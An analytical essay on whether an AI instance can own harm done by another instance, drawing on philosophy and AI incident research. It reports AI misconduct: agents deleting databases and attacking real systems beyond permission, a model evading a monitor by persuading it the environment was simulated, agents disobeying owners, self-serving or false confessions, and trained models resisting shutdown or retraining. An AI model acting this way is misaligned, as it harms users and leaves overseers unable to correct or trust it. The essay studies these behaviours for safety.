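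Suppose an A-corp has $20,000, and one of its instances sends a false tip that costs the police $5,000 in wasted work. When the company pays, its other instances have less money to run on, though they did nothing wrong. The A-corp has therefore created some of the solidarity that Feinberg thought group liability needs. If the wasted work had cost $50,000, the police could get at most $20,000 from the company. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, which normally protects an owner's other property, so the police would have to persuade a court to make an exception for the remaining $30,000, perhaps because the owner had put too little money into the company.

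Under this scheme, an instance shares in a debt if it belongs to the same A-corp as the instance that did the harm. Two instances of Haiku 4.5 could belong to different A-corps, and a Claude and a GPT could belong to the same one. An A-corp can make decisions and has something to pay with, which the membership argument lacked when the group was every instance of a model. The detective's Claude owes nothing under this scheme, because nobody has set up an A-corp that includes both it and the sender.

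The prediction that A-corps will sort themselves into coherent agents is the weakest part of the proposal. Bankruptcy takes time, and a badly run A-corp with a lot of computing power could do great damage before its money ran out. Paying for a harm is also different from being responsible for it. List suggested that people could agree in advance to take on liability for an AI system. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* responds that such agreements can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only where there is already an independent reason to hold the group responsible. Likewise, an A-corp's payment to the police would not settle whether any AI had been at fault.

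Blycha and colleagues would keep AIs from becoming legal persons of any kind. In their scheme, an independent registry lists each AI system as a legal object and ties it to at least one identified legal person. The police would know whom to sue, and the defendant might well have more money than an A-corp. But the scheme does not solve the problem of the Walmart employee, since any penalty would fall on the people and companies behind the AI.

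### The lorry driver and the broken vase

The mother who pays for the window doesn't represent anyone. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known account of why people do such things in his essay "Moral Luck" (1976). In his example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who sees the accident will be sorry that it happened, but the driver will feel something that even his passenger would not. Williams called this agent-regret. It isn't guilt, because the driver need not think he did anything wrong. His friends will rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault, but we would have doubts about a driver who agreed too quickly. He may also want to do something for the child's family, even if an insurer has already paid them.

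Susan Wolf's "The Moral of Moral Luck" (2001) compares two careless drivers, only one of whom kills a child. Wolf thinks they are equally at fault, but that something would be wrong with the unlucky driver if he felt no worse than the other. She explains this by a virtue that has no name in English. People who have it are willing to answer for the effects of what they do, and they interpret "what they do" more generously than anyone could demand. Someone with this virtue who tripped over a friend's cat and broke a vase would offer to pay for it without first working out whether they had been careless. Wolf thinks this is a virtue because we affect one another by accident all the time, and someone who accepted responsibility only for results they intended would be holding themselves apart from the world they live in.

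David Enoch, in "Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency" (2012), denies that bad luck can make the lorry driver responsible for the death, but he argues that the driver can take responsibility for it, and perhaps should. This is something like making a promise. If you promise to help a friend move house, you owe the friend help that you may not have owed before. By taking responsibility, the driver likewise comes to owe the family a response that he did not owe them before.

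This power has limits. Nobody alive today can take responsibility for the fall of Rome. Enoch calls the area around the edge of a person's agency its "penumbra", after the partial shadow around a full one. The accidental effects of our acts lie inside it, and so may some things our children or countries do.

### Is another instance's act close enough?

Williams's account gives the detective's Claude little basis for agent-regret. He thought people could feel it only about their own acts or, at most, about acts in which they saw themselves as taking part. The detective's Claude is like a driver who hears that a colleague at the same firm has had an accident. The virtue Wolf describes also starts from something one has done, even if that is interpreted generously.

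Enoch's account is more promising, because it covers acts that are someone else's, such as a child's or a country's. But parents bring up their children, and citizens vote and pay taxes, whereas the detective's Claude did nothing to produce the instance that sent the tip or to put it in front of a murder page. The two instances share an origin, so they are more like siblings. If your brother breaks a neighbour's vase and disappears, you might well pay for it, and the neighbour might think better of you, but few people would say you had done wrong if you didn't pay.

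The detective has a good reason to connect the two instances. They share a name, the same company runs them, and the detective can reach only one of them. It would be cold for Claude to reply "That was nothing to do with me", just as it would be for a sibling. So the tip may be just inside the penumbra, where Claude may take responsibility for it but doesn't have to. This is a judgement about an unusual case, and someone who drew the penumbra slightly more narrowly and left the tip out would not be making an obvious mistake.

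Other cases are clearer. If an agent starts several copies of itself with sensible instructions and one of them does harm that nobody could have foreseen, the agent is in much the same position as the lorry driver, because the harm came from something it did. An instance that takes over a half-finished task from another resembles a doctor who takes over a colleague's patient and has to deal with the colleague's mistake without being to blame for it. By contrast, if a stranger fine-tunes Haiku 4.5 on harmful data, the fine-tune's conduct is well outside the penumbra of any ordinary Haiku instance, because involvement in the harm matters more here than how similar the weights are.

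An instance should also take on only what it can finish before the conversation ends, unless a person or company has agreed to do the rest. A mother can promise to pay for a window next week because she will still be there, but an instance may end with the conversation.

### Regret without feeling

Agent-regret is a feeling, and the detective's Claude may not have any. If it wrote that it would carry this for a long time, it would be wrong at least about the length of time, since its context will probably be gone by the evening. Defenders of the view can drop the requirement of regret and keep the rest, because Wolf's virtue is partly a matter of what people are willing to do, and Enoch describes an act. For example, a reserved person who pays for the vase and says little has still taken responsibility for it.

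That reply works only if the words lead to some action. The lorry driver's visit to the family means something partly because it is hard for him. Claude gives up nothing when it writes "I'll take responsibility for that", and an offer to pay is worth very little from someone with no money. An A-corp would improve matters, since it would have money to pay with. For now, the most an instance can offer is useful work, such as an hour spent checking a police department's other tips. If it has no such work to offer, it would do better to acknowledge the harm without saying that it takes responsibility.

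### Owning too much

A model that readily takes on blame is also easy to exploit. One of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied had published the names of six researchers without asking them. One of the six complained, as a test. The agent apologised and offered to remove the name, which seems proportionate, but the researcher rejected each offer as not enough. The agent went on to delete information from its memory, agreed to leave the server where it worked, and stopped answering people who had nothing to do with the dispute. It refused to erase its memory completely, and it stayed on the server after its owner told it to.

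Shapira and colleagues write that the agent "conflates remediation with obedience". They think the pressure worked because the agent really had done something wrong. A model that also answers for its copies would give people many more opportunities to apply this pressure, because anyone could complain about another conversation that the model has no way to check. Copilot's apology for a conversation it knew nothing about shows how easily this could happen. But a model can take responsibility without letting the injured person decide the remedy. The mother can pay for the neighbour's window, refuse a demand for a new car, and still have taken responsibility. A model could likewise help only with harms that it can confirm, in proportion to the damage, and leave anything larger to whoever is in charge of it.

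The other danger is that a model's willingness to answer for others helps the guilty escape blame. Arendt saw this in Germany after the war, where the cry "We are all guilty" sounded noble but helped to excuse people who really were guilty, because "where all are guilty, nobody is." If every Claude apologised for the tip, readers might stop asking who had approved the test.

In principle, holding one more party responsible doesn't make the others less responsible. In Michael Zimmerman's example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several people push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle, and the first ones don't become less responsible if others join in. List similarly thinks that people remain answerable for their part in operating, authorising or designing an AI system, whatever we conclude about the system. But newspapers and police departments have limited time, and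 a chatbot's apology may take up some of it, as critics of the Grok coverage feared. Arendt's distinction offers some protection, because a model that says it will help, without saying that it is guilty, leaves the question of guilt open for the people who should face it.

### Two answers for the detective

If the argument is about membership and office, what Claude can say depends on what Anthropic has authorised. In the ordinary Claude app, where it has no authority to speak for the company, Claude might say: "Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, sent the invented sighting during a test the company was running, not in this conversation. Anthropic owes you an answer for that. It hasn't authorised me to give one, so I can't apologise on its behalf, but I can show you what it has published and help you write to it." If Anthropic had given Claude the job of dealing with the police and had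 approved a statement, Claude could say "we": "I'm replying on behalf of Anthropic. One of our models sent your department an invented sighting on July 18 during a test, and we didn't tell you until October 7. We're sorry for both."

A Claude that took responsibility on its own behalf would not need Anthropic's permission, but it could offer only what it could do itself. It might say, "Another Claude sent that before this conversation began, so I'm not to blame for it. But it did come from a Claude, so I'll treat helping you with it as my job, not a favour. If you're worried about other tips, we can go through them now and look for signs that an AI made them up. I can't tell you why the test was set up that way or make sure it doesn't happen again. Anthropic has to answer for that, and you'd be right to expect it to."

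## Whether an instance can give a true account of what another did

Most of the answers suggested so far for the detective's Claude start from the facts that Haiku 4.5 sent the tip during one of Anthropic's tests and made up the sighting. The four views disagree about what Claude should add, but under any of them an acknowledgement is worth little if Claude gets the facts wrong. Claude has no memory of the test, so it can only know about it from training, a search, a transcript or the person asking.

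### What an instance has to go on

Haiku 4.5's training cutoff came long before the tip, and a later Claude that learned about it from news stories would also have learned any mistakes in them. The later model also has to know that it is a Claude. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash both said they were Claude 2.0 when asked questions such as "Which version of Claude are you?" These were older models without a reasoning stage, running without the usual instructions that include a chatbot's name, and the question assumed they were Claude. Still, a model that can misidentify itself can also misjudge whether a news story is about it.

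An instance can search for events after its training cutoff, but the sources it finds may be wrong or out of date. Anthropic disclosed three cybersecurity incidents in July 2026 and found a fourth in August, in transcripts that its first search had missed. In its September report, Anthropic wrote that a malicious software package stayed online for about 90 minutes and that one model broke into several neighbouring systems. The package was actually online for less than an hour, and the model got into only one of the systems. An instance that read the report before it was corrected would have repeated both errors in good faith, so instances should give the source and publication date of their information.

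A transcript is the best record of what a model did, but it usually includes the model's reasoning, which can mislead a reader. Anthropic tested whether a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded it that the whole environment was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning from the internal research model's transcript had the opposite effect. The monitor had caught that incident only because the model wrote about the harm it was causing, and it flagged nothing from the actions alone. Someone investigating an incident should therefore have a model read the transcript both with and without the reasoning.

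That leaves the user's word, which is often all an instance has.

### A false accusation

Suppose someone tells Claude that it also sent a false tip to the police in Pittsburgh, and no such tip exists. Claude should reply that it can't confirm this, but it might apologise instead, as Copilot did for a conversation it knew nothing about.

Training a model to be friendly can make this more likely. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared ordinary models with versions trained to sound warmer. On the original test questions, the warm versions' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France was London, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed emotion. A person who wrongly thinks an AI has harmed them will probably both state that belief and express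 emotion.

Some models also report on themselves unreliably. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which researchers have often used for experiments on hidden behaviour, has only a limited ability to report on itself. A model like that could make a false confession even without pressure from the user.

The rate of false confessions determines how much a confession is worth. Imagine that 100 people accuse a model of something and ten of them are right. If the model confesses to everything, its confessions tell us nothing. If it confesses to all ten true accusations and to 20% of the 90 false ones, it makes 28 confessions, of which ten are true, or about 36%. If it confesses to only 1% of the false ones, about 92% of its confessions are true. (All these figures are invented.)

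A model can also leave the wrong impression without confessing. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) argues that users may keep a false belief if a model corrects it indirectly or mixes the correction with agreement. If Claude first told the accuser that they were right to raise this and that it understood how upsetting it must be, they might miss a later sentence saying it had found no evidence. It would be clearer to start with "I can't find any report of a tip like that, and I can't see other conversations, so I don't know whether it happened. Anthropic has the records and could check."

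### The Replit agent's account of its own mistake

The instance that did the harm can also get the facts wrong. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the company Replit. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had told it not to change anything. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent called this "a catastrophic failure on my part" and wrote, "I destroyed months of work in seconds."

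The agent was right that it had deleted the database and ignored its instructions. But it also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried anyway, and the AI Incident Database quotes what he posted afterward: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." If he had believed the whole confession, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

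SaaStr said the agent "lied", but also wrote that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollbacks, so it may have guessed. In response, Replit gave the agent access to the documentation, which should improve its answers whether or not it becomes more remorseful.

Lemkin's questions shaped other parts of the confession. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent rated the disaster 95 out of 100 because someone had prompted it to score itself. The agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking" when Lemkin pressed it for a reason. Nobody has shown that anything like panic took place, but both Fortune and SaaStr repeated the word in their accounts of the cause. A later model that learns about the case from these articles will pick up an explanation that an agent first gave to an angry customer.

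Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin asked for a grovelling apology letter to Replit's support staff, and argues that forcing a model to admit its mistakes is a really bad idea. That seems too strong if it means never asking a model what happened. Lemkin needed to know what the agent had deleted, and asking it was a reasonable way to start. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged its claim that the data was gone.

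Newer models have produced similar confessions. Notebookcheck reported that a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent then wrote that it had broken every safety rule it had been given. An engineer would still have to check that confession against the rules and the logs, because a model can exaggerate its faults as easily as hide them.

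### Questioning a model about its own transcript

Anthropic investigated its cybersecurity incidents partly by questioning the models involved. Researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen point, added a message from a human asking about the situation, and had the model answer. They repeated this at many points and with different questions. The instance that answered had the same weights as the original and the same context up to the cutoff, so this is about as close as anyone can get to interviewing the instance that did the harm.

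In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. When Anthropic asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems, the answer depended heavily on where in the transcript the question came. Shortly after deciding on the upload, the model acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 of nearly 1,900 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package. It rose to about 40% late in the task, after the software had condensed the model's context for the second time. An investigator could therefore get opposite accounts of the same plan from the same weights, depending on how much of the transcript the model had been given.

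Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question said that its reply was a private note that the operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13% for an ordinary question). Anthropic suggests that the model was holding back its concerns when it wrote to humans, but describes the effect as not large. Most of the private answers still denied any harm.

When Mythos 5 conceded that it might be doing harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the concession and insisted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, the target was real, but Mythos 5 initially put the chance of that at 5%. After the researchers pointed out that it had promised not to proceed against a real target, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2%.

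Pressing Claude Opus 4.7 about its attack on a real company had the opposite effect. When asked whether it was authorised to access the company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When the researchers then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had no permission. In one answer it also listed things it should not have done, including running a command that had probably deleted a real user's account. That detail is especially useful because the company can check its records for the missing account.

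The internal research model admitted fault most readily. During its task, it had tested whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was not. The researchers told it that it had accepted evidence for a simulation while explaining away evidence against one, and asked whether that was biased. It agreed at least partly in all of its answers and fully in 60%, and in 28% it also concluded that the internet was real.

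This was a leading question. The model probably had been biased, but the 100% figure doesn't prove it, because the model might have agreed with any criticism put to it so confidently. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same question about a transcript in which the reasoning had been fair and see how often the model still confessed. Anthropic also found that the more neutral question "What's going on?" often got a different answer from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

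Anthropic had itself relied too heavily on what the models wrote. Its July 30 report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The September report withdrew this explanation. Claude's reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the targets were simulated, despite considerable evidence against it, and Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Anthropic had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. A model answering questions about another instance will often be under similar pressure, since the user is waiting and the written reasoning is the easiest explanation to find.

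### A fresh copy as a witness

An instance that took no part in the events can judge some of the evidence better than the one that did. Fresh instances of Mythos 5 that saw the incident's outputs one at a time judged 79% of them to come from real systems. The acting instance clearly said that what it saw came from a real system in about 1% of its steps, treated it as part of the simulation in 72%, and ignored the question in the other 27%.

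The two figures are not quite comparable, because the fresh instances had to answer a question that the acting instance could leave unanswered. That can't explain the whole gap, since in most of its steps the acting instance did answer, and its answer was wrong. The comparison is fairer for the internal research model, because Anthropic looked only at the period when the model was actively trying to decide whether the internet was real. Separate instances judged 66% of the evidence from that period to point to the real internet, while the acting instance did so for 31%.

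The detective's Claude might give a reliable account of the Philadelphia test if Anthropic gave it the logs, even though it remembers nothing. It would have no unfinished task to justify and no earlier decision to defend. Agreement among several copies would be weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses, because the copies have the same weights and are likely to make the same mistakes. An investigator would learn more by also asking a different model or a person.

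Newer versions may give a truer account of what happened than the model that acted. Anthropic loaded the incident transcripts into nine models and questioned them as if they were in the middle of the task. Mythos 5 admitted bias in its own transcript only about 23% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 admitted bias almost every time in every transcript. Mythos 5.1 also recognised most often that the systems in the Mythos 5 and research-model transcripts were real (about 65% and 79% of the time). But Anthropic counted "yes" as the better answer to both questions, so a model that simply agreed with its questioner would have scored just as well. Anthropic also warns that a model may be less forthcoming about its own actions than about another model's.

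### Whether models go easy on their own acts

People tend to defend decisions they have already made, and models show a similar bias. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and other actions for quality or risk. The same action appeared sometimes in a user's message, as something to review, and sometimes in the model's own earlier reply, so that the model seemed to be reviewing what it had just done.

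The models were more lenient with actions in their own replies. In one test, they had followed malicious instructions hidden in the files and written code with a security hole. They were five times as likely to approve this code when it appeared in their own replies. Another test measured how well a model's ratings separated working code from broken code, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.99 when the model reviewed its code in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so in a later turn of the same conversation, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in a single reply. Giving models more time to reason did not consistently help.

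Telling a model "you wrote this" made little difference to its ratings, which usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale whoever the researchers named as the author. The bias was strongest when the model had written the code and could see it in its own earlier reply. The detective could therefore paste the Haiku 4.5 transcript into a new conversation, say that a Claude had produced it, and probably get a fairly impartial reading. If Anthropic instead resumed the instance that sent the tip, that instance would have the full context, but it would be judging its own earlier replies, which is when models are most lenient.

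The name a model is given can also affect its judgement. Lehr and colleagues asked models to match good and bad words with the names of rival chatbots. When GPT-4o had not been told its name, it showed no real preference between GPT and Claude. It favoured GPT in 91% of its choices when told it was ChatGPT, and Claude in more than 99% when told it was Claude. It also came to prefer the maker of whichever model it thought it was. Models showed similar favouritism when assessing job candidates and security software.

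The two studies don't contradict each other, because a model may rate a particular piece of code fairly while still favouring its own maker. Neither study tested how models explain an accident, but both are consistent with a Claude describing the false tip accurately and then making excuses for Anthropic's 72-day delay in finding it. The police should therefore not rely on a Claude to assess how well Anthropic behaved.

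### Teaching models to confess

If a model's first answer can't be trusted, developers could train it to be more honest when asked what it has done. Li, Phuong and Tan tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Spilling the Beans* (2025). They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. They followed each answer with a question about whether it was true, and trained the model both to give the false answers and to admit to them afterwards.

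They then gave the model longer tasks, with instructions that included a secret goal and told it to keep that goal confidential. In one task, it had to book flights for a group of visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a secret goal. The trained model nearly always did, and it wrongly claimed to have one in 0% to 1% of the cases where there was none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secret goals it admitted to with the share of its admissions that were true, was 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the original. When questioned further, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

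A confession is informative because false admissions are so rare. But the model was reporting what its instructions told it to do, not what it had done. It completed the secret goal in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, and confessed to having the goal whether or not it had completed it. In the Philadelphia case, this kind of honesty might reveal what Haiku 4.5's instructions contained but not whether it had pressed "submit". The training also made the model less obedient in general. When a user's request conflicted with the operator's instructions, it followed the operator 61% of the time, down from 72%.

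Li and colleagues also tested something close to the detective's situation. They had the fine-tuned model answer questions about transcripts produced by its parent, the original GPT-4.1. It detected secret goals almost as well as before, but it recovered fewer of the details and was easier to mislead with a cover story. Its answers were still much better than the original model's.

The training worked well only if the confessions matched what the model believed. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 very hard questions that it consistently got wrong. When they trained it to call its answers false, although it apparently believed them, most of the improvement in honesty disappeared. When they trained it to stand by those wrong answers, much of the improvement came back. Teaching a model to accept every accusation would therefore probably not make it more honest, and would make false confessions more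 common.

No tool can yet settle whether a confession or a denial is sincere. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a hidden habit and deny it. One had learned to assume that its user was a woman. It used feminine endings when it translated the user's sentences into French, then wrote that it had no information about the user's gender. Lie detectors based on the models' internal activity or the probabilities of their answers had worked fairly well on models that were told to lie, with typical accuracy between 0.81 and 0.85. On the 13 trained models, typical accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A detector that read the models' private reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the deception.

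Anthropic had a similar problem with Mythos 5. The company examined 234 actions where the model had called its environment simulated, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. For 44 of them, the output suggested that the model was representing the environment as real. The tool can produce false statements, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't write down. Investigators can be much surer that Mythos 5 uploaded the package, because PyPI received it and 15 outside systems installed it.

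## What happens when models are trained to identify with their copies

Suppose Anthropic wanted Claude to take responsibility for the false tip whichever instance the detective reached. It could train the model on examples in which Claude writes "I sent that tip" about a conversation it took no part in. The examples would teach Claude how to answer the police, but also that "I" includes its copies. A model that has learned this may answer differently when someone proposes to shut a copy down, retrain it or make another.

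Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, ran the experiment that comes closest to this. They trained models to give one of five answers about what "I" refers to:

- Weights: one exact set of trained numbers, wherever it runs. Changing the numbers makes a different individual.
- Instance: one running process and its context. Another process with the same context is someone else.
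- Family: the whole line of checkpoints, fine-tunes and successors in a model series.
- Goal: the outcome the model is working towards. Any system pursuing the same outcome is the same self.
- Preference: the model's stable dispositions. Anything that has them is the same self.

These answers roughly follow older philosophical theories of identity, but the experiment doesn't depend on any of them being right. For each answer, Hao and Ho built 1,200 short dialogues from 100 questions about identity and eleven paraphrases of each. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the replies, and Claude Opus 5 checked that no dialogue expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgement, or made any claim about consciousness. A dialogue could state that the model ends when the last copy of its weights is gone, but not that this would be bad.

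The researchers trained five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on each set of dialogues. The 25 variants and the five originals then had to make decisions about their own future. Several of these involved an identical deployment, a separately running system with the same weights, memories, context, goal, preferences and tools.

### What the trained models chose

These figures are averages over the five models.

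| What "I" refers to | Calls an identical deployment "me" | Agrees to let it take over | Approves a copy of itself | Makes its successor a continuation of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | under 1% | 47% | 15% | 4% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 53% | 11% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 42% | 48% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 43% | 44% |
| Preference | 83% | 84% | 45% | 43% |
| Instance | 0% | 11% | 24% | 10% |

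The family figure in the first column understates how closely those variants identified with the copy, because when they said the other deployment was not "me", they usually added that both belonged to the same lineage.

If a model let another deployment take over, its own process would end and its weights would be deleted. The variants trained to identify with their weights agreed to this 74% of the time when the replacement was an identical deployment, but only 18% of the time when it came from an unrelated model series. Their choices apparently depended more on whether the weights survived than on which machine ran them.

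The proposal to copy the model offered no practical benefit, because the new environment already had a system that could do the work. Even so, average approval rose from 15% in the original models to between 42% and 53% in those trained on the four self-conceptions that allow a model to exist in several places at once (weights, family, goal and preference). Gemma was an exception, with approval falling from 69% in the original model to between 3% and 12% in these four variants. In the other four models, approval rose from under 2% to between about 49% and 64%. Approval for copying an unrelated deployment also rose, from zero to between 16% and 29% for the same four self-conceptions, so some of the increase was not specific to models copying themselves.

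In the successor scenario, the model was building its replacement and had to choose how that successor would see itself. The original models nearly always chose a separate individual that took instructions from the operator. The family, goal and preference variants chose a continuation of themselves almost half the time. The scenario left this choice to the model, and a successor that sees itself as a continuation could still obey its operator, though Hao and Ho describe the choice as going against the operator's instruction. A more worrying option was a successor that would put the old model's instructions above the operator's. The original models never chose it, while the family, goal and preference variants did so 8% to 17% of the time.

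Hao and Ho also report that every kind of variant became more likely than the originals to refuse the loss of whatever it identified with, by between 8 and 52 percentage points. Their model-by-model results show an increase for only three of the five kinds. On average, the weights variants refused to have their weights replaced 71% of the time, up from 53% in the originals. Refusals to end the running process rose from 29% to 62% in the instance variants, and refusals to end the model series rose from 39% to 82% in the family variants. But the goal variants refused a new goal no more often than the originals, and the preference variants refused new preferences slightly less often (91%, down from 97%). The published increases are closer to the gaps between each kind of variant and the other four, so they may come from that comparison instead.

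### What this means for owning a harm

Views about who owns a harm tend to come with ideas about what a model is. The instance view suits a model that sees itself as one conversation, while the shared-fault view suits one that sees itself as its weights, or as its model family if the fault extends to later versions. Training Claude to talk in line with either view could therefore have side effects like those in the experiment.

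None of the self-conceptions is clearly the safest. If Haiku 4.5 tends to invent witnesses, Anthropic would have to change its weights to fix that, and a model that owned the harm ought to accept the change. The weights variants were more likely than the originals to refuse such a change. The family variants refused only 5% of the time, which fits their training, since a family survives changes to any one member. But they were also much more willing than the originals to approve copies and to continue themselves in a successor. Approval for copying rose least in the instance variants, but they refused a simple restart 62% of the time, and a model that resists being switched off is also hard to correct.

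A model can speak for a company, or take responsibility for something outside its own conduct, without identifying with the model that did the harm. A head teacher can apologise for what a predecessor did without thinking they are the same person. If training models to identify with their copies turns out to be risky, that is a reason not to use such training to get models to own harms, but they could still own harms without that identification.

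Hao and Ho never asked the variants about responsibility for harm, so the experiment doesn't show that they would own harms caused by their copies. A model might call a copy "me" and then make excuses for it, as people do for themselves. Khullar's group found that models judge actions more leniently when the actions appear in their own earlier replies. Lehr and colleagues found that models favour whichever chatbot they have been told they are.

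The results themselves also have limits. Hao and Ho trained each variant once, with one random seed, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs. The models chose among fixed options in imaginary situations, with no tools and no way to copy anything. One of the originals, gpt-oss-120b, often declined to decide, so some of the comparisons with it are shaky. An identical deployment shares memories and context as well as weights, so it is a closer relation than the detective would meet.

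### Other changes to how models describe themselves

Chua and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on text containing claims of consciousness, without changing what the models identified as the self. According to Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, the models then expressed sadness about shutdown, dislike of having their reasoning monitored, and a desire for lasting memory and more autonomy, although none of this appeared in the training text. The models remained cooperative on practical tasks. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open-weight models.

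Ishikawa and colleagues trained five small models to express feelings and intentions, and compared them with models trained in the opposite direction. The more human-like models were less likely to flatter when a question invited it, but they also answered less truthfully. That would be a serious drawback in a model meant to give an account of a harm.

Changing how a model describes itself can also affect its beliefs about other things. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of three small models to make them agree more strongly that they were conscious. The models then attributed more of a mind to animals and machines, and expressed more belief in God. Because the researchers intervened while the models ran rather than training them, the result doesn't show that an apology in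 the training data would have similar effects.

Training a model to express remorse might also teach it to underrate its abilities. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions came from one belief about the self, though the reactions rarely stated it. Models that learned to react like someone who feels incapable often claimed not to know facts that they could state correctly. Those that learned to react like someone who feels capable did this only about a sixth to a third as often. Nobody has tested reactions to having caused harm, but a model trained on thousands of abject apologies might also learn that it is incompetent and become less useful.

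### Owning another company's harm

A model that takes responsibility for everything its family does also has to know which family it belongs to. *Some models don’t identify with their official name* describes a test of 102 models that were given no instructions telling them their names. More than a third identified themselves as a different model at least once. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, introduced itself as Claude when someone wrote "hi". Claude Sonnet 4.6, answering in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT in one reply and named DeepSeek as its developer in another.

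A larger survey asked 190 models short identity questions in eight languages. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, although the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. In *STEMMA* (2026), which tested how consistently models identify themselves, most of the models that claimed another developer named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Models could therefore confess falsely most often to harms linked to the best-known developers' models. A Kimi model that mistook itself for Claude, for example, might apologise to the detective for a tip that Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, had nothing to do with.

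The problem should be smaller in practice, because commercial products often give a model its name, which these tests deliberately withheld. An operator could reduce it further by including the exact version, since a model given only the name Claude still can't tell whether it is Haiku 4.5.

The goal and preference self-conceptions could produce the same result even if the model makes no mistake about names. If Claude uses "I" to mean anything that shares its preferences, and a GPT model shares them, then Claude should count the GPT model's conduct as its own. Few people would want Claude to apologise for OpenAI's models for that reason.

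### Whether different wording would help

"A model with my weights did this" is a more cautious statement than "I did this", and it is sometimes exactly true. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two have the same weights, and Fable 5 has extra safeguards. So an instance of Fable 5 could truthfully say this about the malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI. But Fable 5's safeguards pass some cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8. If a question about the package triggered them, Opus 4.8 would write the answer, and the same statement would be false.

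A model can't verify its identity by introspection. When researchers suggested to Kimi K2.5 that it wasn't Claude, it replied in one run that it couldn't inspect its own weights to check and would have to rely on its instructions or on published information.

The cautious wording avoids saying that the speaker and the culprit are the same. It also fits the original models in Hao and Ho's experiment, which almost never called an identical deployment "me", so a model could learn to say it without having to change its view of what it is. But a neutral tone would not necessarily prevent the results Hao and Ho found, because they got them from dialogues with no emotion or values. Training examples that treated "my weights" as what the model is, not just as something it runs on, might have much the same effect as "I did this".

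Wu and colleagues tested something similar by presenting the same reactions either as the model's own replies or as the thoughts of someone called Sam. In the three models they compared, the Sam version shifted the model's other answers about 75% to 81% as much as the own-replies version did. A first-person thought record had less effect than the Sam version, so the word "I" can't explain the difference. The researchers attributed it to whether the model produced the reactions as its own replies. Claude would be giving its own reply to the detective with either wording, which suggests that changing the pronoun might achieve less than hoped. The comparison is loose, though, because Sam was a stranger and not a copy, and the beliefs concerned worth and ability, not identity.

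It may be safer to leave the incident out of training and put the facts in the instructions. When Wu and colleagues described a belief in the prompt, the models mostly favoured answers worded like the description. Training the belief in changed their answers in ways that similar wording didn't explain. Anthropic could give Claude a short factual statement about the tip, and correct the statement if it turned out to be wrong, without training the weights on any claim about who sent it.

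### The missing experiment

Hao and Ho plan to release their variants and training dialogues, so another team could test how the same models respond to harm done by a copy. The team could tell each variant that an identical deployment had sent the police an invented sighting, show it the log, and ask it to write a reply to the detective. They could also run the original scenarios about replacement, retraining and copying, to see whether the variants that took the most responsibility for the false tip also tried hardest to preserve or copy themselves.

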